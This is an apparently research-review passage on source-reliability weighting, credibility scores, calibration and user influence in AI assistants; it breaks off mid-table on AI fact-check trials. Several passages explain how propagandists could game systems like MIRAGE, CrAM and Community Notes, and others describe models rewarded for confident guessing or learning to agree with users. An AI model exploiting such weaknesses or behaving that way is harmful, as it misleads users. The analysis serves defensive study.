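An assistant doesn't have to depend on its model's own judgment of sources. Software can score and select documents before the model reads them, and developers can train a model to follow reliability scores or to learn from a source's record. Most tests of these methods use trivia questions and false documents that the researchers wrote. Such tests show whether a method can use a good reliability score, but not whether anyone could get a fair score for the outlets in a political dispute.

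### Selecting sources and counting votes

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes RA-RAG, a system that weighs sources during retrieval. Before anyone uses it, the system estimates each source's reliability with a form of truth discovery. It turns statements in the documents into test questions, and a language model answers each question separately from each source's documents. Another program replaces answers the documents don't support with "I don't know". The usual rounds of weighted voting and rescoring then set each source's reliability.

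To answer a question, RA-RAG starts with the most reliable source and works down the list until four sources have provided a relevant answer. A weighted vote among those four decides the reply. A source's weight is N times its reliability, minus 1, where N is the number of possible answers. With nine possible answers, a source that is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 7.1, and one that is right 60 percent of the time gets 4.4. The first weight is 1.6 times the second, which is close to the ratio of 1.7 that the Bayesian rule gives if sources spread their errors evenly over the wrong answers.

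Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG with nine simulated sources, each with documents on about 60 percent of the questions. Reliable sources were right 90 percent of the time and unreliable ones 10 percent. The table shows the percentage of general-knowledge questions that a small model, Llama 3 8B, answered correctly.

| Unreliable sources out of nine | Ordinary retrieval | Equal votes | RA-RAG | Weights from true reliabilities |
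|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2 | 74.0 | 73.7 | 74.5 |
| 3 | 50.3 | 68.6 | 71.7 | 71.9 |
| 5 | 40.9 | 55.7 | 67.2 | 67.0 |
| 7 | 29.4 | 32.7 | 55.8 | 55.8 |

RA-RAG did about as well as a system given every source's true reliability, even when seven of the nine sources were unreliable. But each unreliable source picked its false answer independently and at random from nine options, so with seven unreliable sources, the correct answer received an average of 1.5 votes per question and each false answer about 0.4. If all seven had given the same false answer, it would have averaged 3.8 votes, and RA-RAG would probably have learned to trust them, as truth discovery tends to do when most sources share an error.

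The method is practical for large collections. With 1,000 sources, stopping after four relevant answers reduced the average number of model calls per question from 1,000 to about nine, and accuracy fell from 78.0 to 76.8 percent. However, the weights stay fixed until someone updates them, so hackers who took over a reliable account could use its good score to spread false stories.

Hwang and colleagues also tested the reliability estimates on political claims. They collected 492 claims by two unnamed politicians from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, and had GPT-4o mini judge each claim using Google News results. PolitiFact had rated 16.5 percent of Politician A's claims true, and RA-RAG estimated 17.5 percent. The figures for Politician B were 60.6 and 53.9 percent. The system judged at least 93 percent of each politician's claims correctly. It judged 79.5 percent of posts correctly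 for an account that posts breaking news, only about six percentage points better than calling every post true.

The politicians' scores may partly reflect how easily Google News finds existing fact-checks. They also cover only the claims PolitiFact chose to check, and two politicians are too few to reveal partisan bias. The researchers didn't test whether the estimated weights improved answers to political questions.

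Other systems take their scores from a list or a set of rules. *MIRAGE* (2026) assigns each web domain a trust value between 0.20 and 0.90 by matching parts of its address. A claim with n independent supporters scores ln(1 + n), plus half the trust value and a small adjustment for search rank. The designers deliberately made agreement count for more than trust. If search rank is equal, two supporters with the lowest trust value score 1.20, while one supporter with the highest scores 1.14. Under the Bayesian rule, two sources that are right 60 percent of the time count for much less than one that is right 90 percent of the time. With MIRAGE, a propagandist can outscore a highly trusted source of equal search rank by using two poor sites that the software wrongly counts as independent.

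A developer can also have the model read only a curated collection of documents instead of weighing sources itself. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* compared this approach with web search on about 6,000 political claims and found that models needed the curated documents even when they could reason at length and search. This comparison is better evidence about politics than a trivia test. But the approach depends on someone already having checked the subject, and any political bias in choosing the documents would carry over into the answers.

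### Giving the model credibility scores

A simple way to account for reliability when the model writes its answer is to show it where each passage came from. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, reports an experiment that did this with source labels in a system called Astute RAG. The model made little use of the labels. Keeping them raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 points on another.

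In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained small models to use credibility labels when answering questions. They started with about 15,000 examples from existing question sets and labelled each document as high, medium or low in credibility, based on how relevant it was to the question. They then gave GPT-3.5 the correct answer, asked it to write an explanation that referred to the labels, and fine-tuned the small models to produce such explanations.

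In use, the label also reflects a document's age and source. The software starts with a relevance level from 1 to 3, subtracts one level for each fixed period since publication, and then uses the lower of that result and the source's level. A highly relevant page from a poor source therefore gets a low label. So does an old report from an excellent newspaper, which would be a mistake if the question were about a past event.

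For a test on news, the researchers took 480 multiple-choice questions from news quizzes and had language models write fake articles supporting wrong answers. They labelled the real articles as from reliable sources and the fake ones as from unreliable sources. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when three-quarters of the articles were fake.

| Model | Articles without labels | Articles with labels | After training to use labels |
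|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 17.9 | 21.3 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.4 | 22.7 | 48.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.4 | 31.5 | 61.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 43.0 | 27.9 | not trained |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 23.1 | 40.8 | not trained |

Training more than doubled the small models' scores, but not all of that gain came from learning to use credibility. Pan and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B on the same questions without labels or explanations. This version scored 38.3 percent when the test articles had labels, so training on credibility added only about six points. Even the best model got almost 39 percent of the questions wrong, although the labels were perfect and a reader could have found the answer by ignoring every article marked unreliable. The quizzes cover news, but the researchers didn't separate political questions or compare the two political sides.

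*CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reduces the influence of less credible documents without retraining the model. It adjusts the model's attention, the calculation that determines how much each earlier piece of text affects the next word. A model has many attention heads, which perform this calculation in parallel. To find the heads that contribute most to wrong answers, CrAM makes one head at a time ignore a false document and measures how much the probability of the wrong answer falls. In those heads, it then multiplies the attention to each document by a credibility score between 0 and 1 and rescales the results so that they again add up to 1.

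In tests of CrAM, one false document among five cut Llama 3 8B's accuracy on trivia questions from 64.3 to 36.8 percent. CrAM brought accuracy back to 64.4 percent with perfect credibility scores, and to 62.2 percent with scores that GPT-3.5 assigned after reading the documents. Deleting the documents that GPT-3.5 scored low brought it to 57.7 percent. Across three models and two sets of questions, CrAM beat deletion by only 1.4 to 4.5 points when both used GPT-3.5's scores. Most of the benefit therefore came from identifying the false document, and changing the model's attention added a little more.

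On a harder set of questions, replacing perfect scores with GPT-3.5's lowered Llama 3's accuracy by 6.2 points, while CrAM's advantage over deletion was 4.1 points. Better scores would have helped more there than a better way of applying them. The test documents also gave away some answers. With perfect scores, CrAM sometimes did better than the model did with only the good documents, probably because the false documents mentioned the correct answer while denying it.

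A propagandist could make a mediocre page more influential under CrAM by publishing an obviously bad one that appears in the same search results. CrAM calculates each document's multiplier by subtracting the lowest score in the group and dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest. If a search returns two documents scored 10 and 6, they get multipliers of 1 and 0, so the chosen attention heads ignore the second one completely. Adding a third document with a score of 1 raises the second document's multiplier from 0 to 0.56. The method can also be unfair to good sources. If a search returns only two good newspapers, scored 10 and 9, the second gets a multiplier of 0.

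Newer systems use similar tests. *ReliableRAG* (2026) gives Wikipedia documents a reliability score of 10 and invented ones a score of 1 in its ideal test, and has a language model assign the scores in a more realistic one. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) passes trust between related documents and also relies on synthetic contradictions in its tests. A page written to support a wrong trivia answer is easier to classify than a newspaper that reports most things accurately but leaves out scandals in the party it supports.

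Another approach is to look for disagreement between sources after the model has drafted an answer. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) splits the answer into separate claims, checks each one against every retrieved document, and counts the claims that some documents support and others contradict. The model receives this result so that it can revise its answer. The checker identified conflicts with 93.5 percent accuracy on 2,293 examples. But it counts every document equally, so a claim supported by nine copies of a propaganda article and contradicted by one careful investigation appears to have only a mild conflict.

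Adding a trust rating for each document raised the score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, only from 85.03 to 85.19. If the score is a percentage of the full set of 817 questions, the gain is about one question. TruthfulQA is a poor test of source weighting because many models already know the answers, but the result gives no reason to expect much from simply adding ratings to an existing system.

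### Learning whom to trust

A model might also learn about source reliability during training if developers attached each document's origin to its text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put the web address before each document for the first 90 percent of pretraining, then left it out so that the model would also work without addresses. This made training more efficient. The method worked even when meaningless codes replaced the addresses, so its main effect was to show the model which documents came from the same place. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) also found that models learned text prediction faster with addresses attached. These are gains in general ability, and a model that can tell which documents share a source might still treat all sources as equally reliable.

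*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) reports a more direct test of trust. The researchers gave famous people invented names and trained a model on statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra", along with questions and answers about xyz. Each statement began with one of two random codes, which stood for two sources. Statements with one code always fitted the answers, and statements with the other never did. The researchers then trained the model on new statements from both sources, without questions that could reveal which were true. The model absorbed more from the source whose earlier statements had fitted the answers.

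The difference was small, though it grew with the size of the model and with how consistently each code predicted the truth. In one test, the model learned even more from a code it had never seen than from the reliable one, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Still, the experiment shows that ordinary training can teach a model to give one source more weight than another without reliability scores. The statements weren't political. On the web, a model can learn only how well a source's statements fit the rest of the training text, not how often the source is right.

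In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) teach a model to judge sources by their records while it answers. The sources are other AI models that answer examination questions. In the first step, the model sees only how four sources answered five earlier questions, and it writes a short profile of each one's reliability. It then sees the new question, the four sources' answers and its profiles. Separating the steps prevents a persuasive new answer from affecting the profiles. Zhou and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward the smallest models for identifying the most reliable source.

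In the hardest test, one source was always right and three gave plausible wrong answers. Profiles raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on a general examination from 84.4 to 97.8 percent, and that of Qwen 3 4B, a small model, from 70.0 to 82.2 percent. The baseline was the same model with the four new answers but no record of earlier ones. When the sources were ordinary models that were all meant to answer correctly, the gains were smaller, and Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse with profiles (85.6 percent) than without them (87.8 percent), a difference of only two questions out of 90.

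Zhou and colleagues then made the source with the good record give the wrong answer. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy dropped by more than 40 percent, which confirms that the model was using the record. A source could exploit this method by reporting accurately for years and then lying once about something important. Zhou and colleagues warn that reliable sources may later fail or fall under someone else's control.

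Applying the method to politics raises another problem. In the paper, a source's record lists its past answers without marking which were correct, so the model has to grade them itself. That works for exam questions that a strong model can solve. On disputed political questions, a model with a political slant would give better grades to sources that share its slant. A developer could avoid this by supplying a record that fact-checkers have already marked, but would then depend on which claims the fact-checkers chose to check.

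### Rating outlets that nobody has rated

Most of these methods need a score for every source, and human raters can't keep up with new websites. In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 a set of 18 questions about each outlet and trained a simple text classifier to predict Media Bias/Fact Check's rating from the replies. The classifier chose the right level of factual reporting (low, mixed or high) for 80.6 percent of outlets. Always guessing "high" would have been right 57.1 percent of the time. Asking GPT-3.5 for the rating directly was right only 51.0 percent of the time, so its replies to the 18 questions contained information about the outlets that its own ratings didn't reflect.

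But 12 of the 18 questions are about an outlet's stance on people and issues such as Donald Trump, immigration and abortion. Since the classifier uses all the replies together, it could associate certain opinions with low ratings and underrate an accurate outlet that holds them. Comparing its errors on left-leaning and right-leaning outlets with the same factual rating would show whether this happens. The researchers did find that the models favoured popular and American outlets. An owner could also try to raise an outlet's score by planting praise for it in sources that end up in training data.

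Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, hide the outlet's name to keep its reputation from influencing the rating. Their system searches Google for evidence about each article, and a language model classifies the article as factual, mixed or misleading. Newer articles count for more. An article from the outlet's latest year has a weight of 1, one from the year before 1/2, and one from two years before 1/3. If a site published 60 accurate articles in 2024 and 20 misleading ones in 2026, the misleading share would be 25 percent by a simple count and 50 percent after weighting. The weighted share better reflects what the site publishes now.

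This method predicted Media Bias/Fact Check's five-level factual rating for 300 sites with 95 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent without the weights for age. A version of Mujahid and colleagues' method was 84.9 percent accurate on the same sites and made most of its errors on the 30 new ones, about which its language model could have little information. Because some rating levels are rare, the methods were also compared on a measure from 0 to 1 that counts every level equally. The new method scored 0.80 and the older one 0.68.

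A propagandist could still score well by publishing a few false stories among many accurate agency reports, because the system counts articles without weighting them by importance. The system also relies on search results as evidence, and these are least reliable in a data void. Both methods learn from Media Bias/Fact Check, which Liao and Cao describe as contested and centred on the English-speaking world. A classifier that matched the site's ratings perfectly would reproduce any unfairness in them and apply it to thousands of outlets that no human had reviewed.

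A classifier could also achieve high accuracy by recognising a publisher's style instead of judging whether an article is true. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) examined a widely used collection of true and false news in which knowing the publisher was almost enough to predict an article's label. Performance fell to nearly chance on short claims from another collection. The paper recommends collecting true and false articles from the same publisher, for instance from an outlet's own retractions. That would also be a good test of political fairness, because the outlet's politics would stay the same while the accuracy of its articles varied.

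A written profile of a source can give a model more useful information than a numerical score. For a report on a massacre, knowing that the accused government owns the newspaper is more useful than knowing that the newspaper scores 55 out of 100. *MEDIAREF* (2026) collects media background checks, which describe an outlet's ownership, editorial practices, factual record and political orientation. Including political orientation could, however, help a biased model discount the other side. *Attacks by Content* (2025) proposes that an AI system fetch such evidence in a second search, after finding a claim and before deciding whether to believe it. As of October 2025, it reported no known work on how AI agents reason with this kind of evidence.

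### Labels for readers

A company can show readers a reliability score instead of weighing sources for them. Since May 2026, NewsGuard's ratings have appeared in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini. NewsGuard's journalists, as described in the background section, score both political and non-political outlets.

A label makes the judgment visible, so a reader who distrusts NewsGuard can ignore it. But a label alone doesn't change what the assistant has written. It rates only the outlets the answer cites, not better ones the search missed. An answer could also cite a highly rated newspaper for a claim it never published, and the label would make the mistake more convincing. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to give people the same answers with and without labels and see whether the labels helped them reject false claims without also rejecting true ones.

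### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, doesn't rate outlets at all. Users write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful or unhelpful. X shows a note when people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Its published algorithm predicts each rating with this formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

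Here 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. The term μ is the overall average, i_u is how generously user u rates notes, and i_n is how helpful people in general find note n. The last term multiplies the user's viewpoint by the note's viewpoint, f_n, so it is positive when they match and negative when they are opposed. The software uses no data on which party a user supports. It estimates all the values, including the viewpoints, by fitting past ratings as closely as possible while penalising large values. The penalty is five times as strong for i_n as for f_n, so the software attributes support for a note to a shared viewpoint where possible. In the basic version, X shows a note if i_n is at least 0.40.

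Suppose μ is 0.30, all users are equally generous (i_u = 0), and users have a viewpoint of +1 on side A and −1 on side B. The table leaves out the penalties to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Note | Helpful to side A | Helpful to side B | i_n | f_n | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 100% | 0% | 0.20 | 0.50 | No |
| Note with broad support | 90% | 80% | 0.55 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Same note after sabotage | 90% | 48% | 0.39 | 0.21 | No |

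For the partisan note, the formula predicts 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.50 = 1 for side A and 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.50 = 0 for side B. If 90 people on side A and 10 on side B rated it, 90 percent of the ratings would be favourable, but i_n would still be 0.20. One side can't get a note shown just by outnumbering the other, as it could in an ordinary vote.

The last row shows how a group could block a note. If 40 percent of side B's raters always marked it unhelpful, its support on that side would fall from 80 to 48 percent and i_n would drop just below the threshold. Attackers could also rate ordinary notes as side B would, so that the software assigned them side B's viewpoint, and then use their ratings to promote a note that side A wanted.

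Community Notes deals with political claims every day, but it measures whether raters approve of a note, which is only indirect evidence that the note is accurate. A party's supporters may never approve of a correct note about a falsehood popular in their party, and both sides may approve of a mistaken note if they share the mistake. De, Bakker and colleagues (2024) found in *Supernotes* that X showed no note on 91 percent of posts with at least one proposed note, because none had enough support.

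They tried to close this gap with a system in which a language model writes many new notes based on those people have already proposed for a post. A second model, trained on millions of past ratings, predicts how different kinds of users would rate each version, and the system picks the one most likely to win broad approval. In a test on 100 posts, participants preferred the AI-written note to the best existing one 75.2 percent of the time. In July 2025, X began letting AI programs propose notes, while people continued to rate them.

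The AI-written notes drew on notes that people had already researched, so the experiment shows that a model can combine and phrase corrections well, but it doesn't test whether the model could find the facts for a new story. Participants compared how helpful the notes were, so a fluent note containing a mistake might also have done well. A program that writes many versions and keeps the one with the highest predicted approval will choose a false note over a true one whenever the false one scores higher, so someone still has to check the chosen note against the evidence.

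## Confidence: how sure assistants are, how sure they sound and what people come to believe

Even an assistant that weighed every source correctly would often be far from certain. In the earlier example with one good source and three weak ones, the claim had a 73 percent chance of being true. An assistant that stated such claims as fact would be wrong about roughly one in four of them, without warning its users. It could instead say how likely each claim is, but this helps only if its stated confidence matches its accuracy and users take it into account.

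### Measuring calibration

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. To measure it, researchers ask a model many questions with known answers and have it state its confidence in each reply. They then group the replies by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that was correct. Sánchez (2026) did this in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* for six models that had to find facts in a folder of invented financial documents, many of them irrelevant. The table shows two of the six models.

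| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0–59 | 6 | 43% | 17% |
| Fable 5 | 60–79 | 5 | 72% | 100% |
| Fable 5 | 80–89 | 26 | 85% | 65% |
| Fable 5 | 90–100 | 81 | 94% | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60–79 | 2 | 75% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80–89 | 3 | 86% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90–100 | 118 | 98% | 81% |

GPT-5.6 Sol gave confidence ratings of at least 90 percent to 118 of its 123 answers, and 22 of those were wrong, so the ratings were little help in finding its mistakes. Fable 5's ratings covered a wider range, and its most confident answers were right nearly as often as those ratings implied.

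A common summary of such a table is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gaps are 75, 53 and 17 points, so the error is (2 × 75 + 3 × 53 + 118 × 17) / 123, or about 19 points. For Fable 5, it is about 10 points.

These figures are rough because Sánchez asked only 41 questions, three times each, and the scoring software marked some correct answers wrong for their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Across all six models, 72 percent of the answers marked wrong had a stated confidence of 80 or more. A provisional rescoring lowered that share to about half, so confident errors were still common.

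A low calibration error isn't enough to make a model's confidence useful. A model that is right 70 percent of the time and always reports 70 percent confidence has an error of zero, yet its users can't tell which answers to doubt. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on guessing who had written a text. For five of them, stated confidence either was unrelated to whether an answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence differed a lot between models, so a confidence score was a better clue to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right. Guessing authorship is an unusual task, though, and the models may have had little evidence to use.

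The Brier score takes both problems into account. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. An answer given with 80 percent confidence scores 0.04 if right and 0.64 if wrong. A model gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually assigns to its answer being correct.

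ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used this score to compare 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physical reasoning, the exact words of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for picking one of the four options at random and reporting 25 percent confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it was one of the newer models. But the Brier score also rewards accuracy, so a model can beat another on it without being better calibrated.

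### Hard questions and recent events

Models tend to be most overconfident on hard questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, most of them released in 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88 percent confident and 79 percent correct. But on easy sets, they were often less confident than they should have been.

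To vary difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers asked the models to guess the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and current age. The models also stated the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, which the researchers compared with the real probability from official life tables. For guesses within one year, average confidence was 34.2 percent, but the real probability was 9.6 percent. Models that reason at length before answering had an average calibration error of 3.7 points, compared with 15.0 for the others. Disputed claims are usually hard, so an assistant's confidence probably deserves more suspicion on those than on ordinary trivia.

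The best measurements for current models on recent public events come from forecasting. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight models on 287 yes-or-no questions about politics, the economy, health and other subjects. One question was whether British economic growth would be higher in the second quarter than in the first. The models had to forecast as of 1 July 2026 and could search only material published before that date. The researchers then scored the forecasts against what happened.

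GPT-6 Astra had a calibration error of 5.8 points and Claude Opus 5.5 had an error of 11.0, although their overall scores were close. Search improved the scores of all eight models and the calibration of seven. On 54 questions that people were also betting on at the prediction market Polymarket, the leading models did about as well as the market price. But even the best model's error was only about 31 percent lower than the error from answering 50 percent to every question. On about a quarter of the questions, the models did worse on average than if they had answered 50 percent, with or without search.

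In some of these failures, the models weighed sources poorly. Several gave more weight to a specific but unofficial report, such as a launch date relayed on social media, than to a newer official statement. Wang and colleagues suggest that a report's precision influenced the models more than its source or date. In another case, published forecasts all overestimated a film's opening weekend. Search returned those forecasts, so it couldn't correct the error. Search also helped little or not at all on geopolitics, where most of the coverage was commentary and competing predictions.

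Measuring calibration requires known answers, and some political disputes never get an answer that both sides accept. If fact-checkers supply the answers, a model that shares their mistakes will look well calibrated. Forecasts are a partial substitute for disputed facts because events eventually settle them. However, the forecasting scores leave out some questions, mostly political ones, that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined to answer.

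Models may contain better information about their accuracy than their stated confidence reflects. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's internal state holds a well-calibrated signal of whether its answer is right, but that this signal is almost unrelated to the one behind its stated confidence. Steering the stated confidence to match the internal signal reduced the calibration error. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) combined a model's internal certainty with the consistency of its reasoning, and the resulting measure was better calibrated than stated confidence on three fact-checking datasets. Its system used this measure to decide whether to answer at once or search further.

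Training on real outcomes also improves calibration. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a small open model on about 2,100 forecasting questions and cut its calibration error from 18.5 to 12.8 points.

### Why training can reward guessing

Models often sound sure when they are wrong, even if they have usable information about their own accuracy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this problem to both stages of training. In pretraining, some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper's analysis predicts that a model with only pretraining will give false answers about at least a fifth of birthdays, even if the text contains no errors.

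Post-training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but most of the usual tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit. A developer who chooses the model with the highest scores will therefore tend to choose one that guesses.

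A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs k points, and abstaining scores 0. A model that is right with probability p can expect the following score if it answers:

expected score = p − k(1 − p)

If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses k points, answering raises a model's expected score only if its probability of being right, p, is greater than k/(1 + k). With no penalty, answering always helps. With a penalty of 1 point it helps above 50 percent confidence, with 3 points above 75 percent, and with 9 points above 90 percent. A model that is 60 percent sure can expect to gain 0.6 points per answer when errors carry no penalty and to lose 0.6 when the penalty is 3 points. Kalai and colleagues propose that ordinary tests adopt such penalties and state them in each question, so that a model can learn to adjust its answers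 to the penalty.

Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the search fails to settle the question. In a data void, the assistant should abstain, but a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers would reward it for repeating the only story it found.

For news, someone also has to choose the penalty, and that choice can be partisan even if every probability is correct. Suppose an assistant reports accusations against one party when it is 60 percent sure but requires 90 percent for the other. Its users would hear many more accusations against the first party, even if it weighed every source fairly. The threshold should therefore be the same for comparable claims about either side.

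*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that post-training can teach a model to sound sure, because human graders often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites research in which models trained to imitate example answers tended to become well calibrated, while models trained to maximise a reward became overconfident.

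### How much evidence stands behind a belief

Two models can assign the same 70 percent probability and revise it very differently after new evidence. Suppose fact-checkers have found 6 of 8 claims correct at one outlet and 69 of 98 at another. The Bayesian estimate from the theory section, (correct + 1) / (checked + 2), is 70 percent for both. If fact-checkers then find only two of ten more claims from each outlet correct, the first outlet's estimate falls to 9/20, or 45 percent, and the second's falls to 72/110, or 65 percent.

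In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a belief's content, which is the current estimate, from its weight, which is the amount of evidence it is worth. They measured weight with coin tosses. A model first received 64 tosses, either as a full list or as total numbers of heads and tails, and then saw 16 new ones. If the new tosses affected its answer as much as all the earlier evidence did, the earlier belief was worth 16 tosses. For an ideal reasoner, it would be worth 64 in either format.

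The nine open models gave the same 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when they were presented as a list, and 9 to 151 when they were presented as a summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. The wording of the question also changed the weight. But when three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the counts, added the new tosses, and gave the evidence a weight of 58 to 67 in either form. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 were close to 64 in both forms, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55 to 73 percent of the weight it gave the list.

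The researchers also told models that a source had reported a certain probability of heads, and that its earlier reports had been accurate either 95 or 55 percent of the time. A good reasoner would discount the less reliable source from the start and drop its report once the tosses contradicted it. Of the six models they examined most closely, only Qwen3-32B did both.

Coin tosses are much simpler than news, and the amount of evidence behind an estimate matters more for some judgments than for others. When an assistant judges a single claim from independent sources of known reliability, it can apply the weighting rule using only the current odds, however many sources produced them. But the length of a source's record matters a great deal when the assistant is estimating how reliable that source is. An assistant that reduces an outlet's history to "this outlet is usually accurate" could lose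 that information, and one bad week might then change its opinion far too much or not at all. It would be safer to keep counts of the outlet's accurate and inaccurate reports and have the model calculate with them.

### When a user disagrees

New evidence often comes from the user, who may tell the assistant that it is wrong. Under the weighting rule, this counts as one more report, and it should lower the assistant's confidence only as far as the user's reliability on such matters warrants. If the user repeats the denial without giving a reason, the assistant's confidence should not fall further. Counting each repetition as new evidence is the same mistake as counting copies of an agency report separately, and it would eventually lead the assistant to give in.

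Post-training can encourage this mistake. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites research showing that human graders prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their scores may learn to agree with users. The Learn2Discern test described earlier measured something close to this. When a user reported that an outlet gave a different figure, some models gave up correct answers far more often than others. However, these users cited an outlet and didn't insist on an opinion of their own.

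The way a statement is phrased can matter as much as the evidence for it. When Li, Wu and colleagues told models to assume a particular probability of heads, no model revised it in response to contrary tosses under one wording of the question, but four did under another. Following an assumption is reasonable in an exercise, but a user who writes "assume that the Danish pilot existed" has given no evidence that he did. An assistant should be able to reason from the assumption without later presenting it as a fact.

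Users also choose which answers to challenge. CNTI, a research centre that studies news and technology, interviewed people in the United States and India who use chatbots at least weekly and follow current events. *Where Information Comes From* reports that they checked answers mainly when the stakes were high or when an answer contradicted what they already thought. Many responded to a suspected mistake by gently asking the chatbot to correct it. If the assistant gives in too easily, this habit protects users' existing beliefs, because they don't challenge wrong answers that match those beliefs and the assistant retracts correct answers when they object.

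### What people hear in an answer

The interviews suggest people judge an answer's certainty by its appearance more than by any stated probability. Most interviewees took cited sources as a sign of accuracy, and few opened the links every time. One American said there was no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". Only one person asked how much weight the chatbot had given to each source. Interviews like these can't show how common such habits are, but they suggest an assistant could sound more certain just by adding links, even if the linked pages don't support its answer.

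People most often checked an answer by asking a second chatbot. Agreement between two chatbots is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources, because different companies' models tend to make the same mistakes. Sánchez found that the six models in the document test were right and wrong on many of the same questions. The average correlation was 0.43, or 0.21 after the provisional rescoring, where 0 would mean that one model's errors did not help predict another's.

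Interviewees also forgave chatbots more readily than they forgave news outlets. Well over half remembered getting inaccurate information from a chatbot at least once, but this had not put them off using one. An overconfident assistant may therefore lose few users over the kind of mistakes that can drive readers away from a newspaper.

### Trials of AI corrections

In experiments, language models have changed what people believe, but a model's success in persuading people is no evidence that it is right. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported that conversations with a language model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) cites a preliminary 2026 study by Costello and others that found models "as effective at increasing conspiracy belief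 as decreasing it".

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, an early trial of AI fact-checks on news headlines, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed people ChatGPT's verdict on each headline. ChatGPT identified 90 percent of the false headlines but called only 15 percent of the true ones true. Its fact-checks did not reliably help people tell true headlines from false ones, and they harmed people's judgment when ChatGPT was wrong or unsure. A fact-checker that confirms so few true headlines can do little to increase trust in true news, even if it detects falsehoods well.

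He and colleagues ran two newer trials with 705 Americans in total. They built two chatbots on GPT-5.1 with web search. One searched left-leaning outlets and wrote from a left-leaning perspective, and the other did the same from the right. Both also consulted fact-checking sites where possible. Each participant rated their trust in eight political headlines on a scale of 1 to 5, discussed each headline with a chatbot, and rated it again. In the first trial, 412 people used both chatbots, for four headlines each. In the second, 293 people chose one chatbot for all eight. The table shows the average change in trust.

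| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

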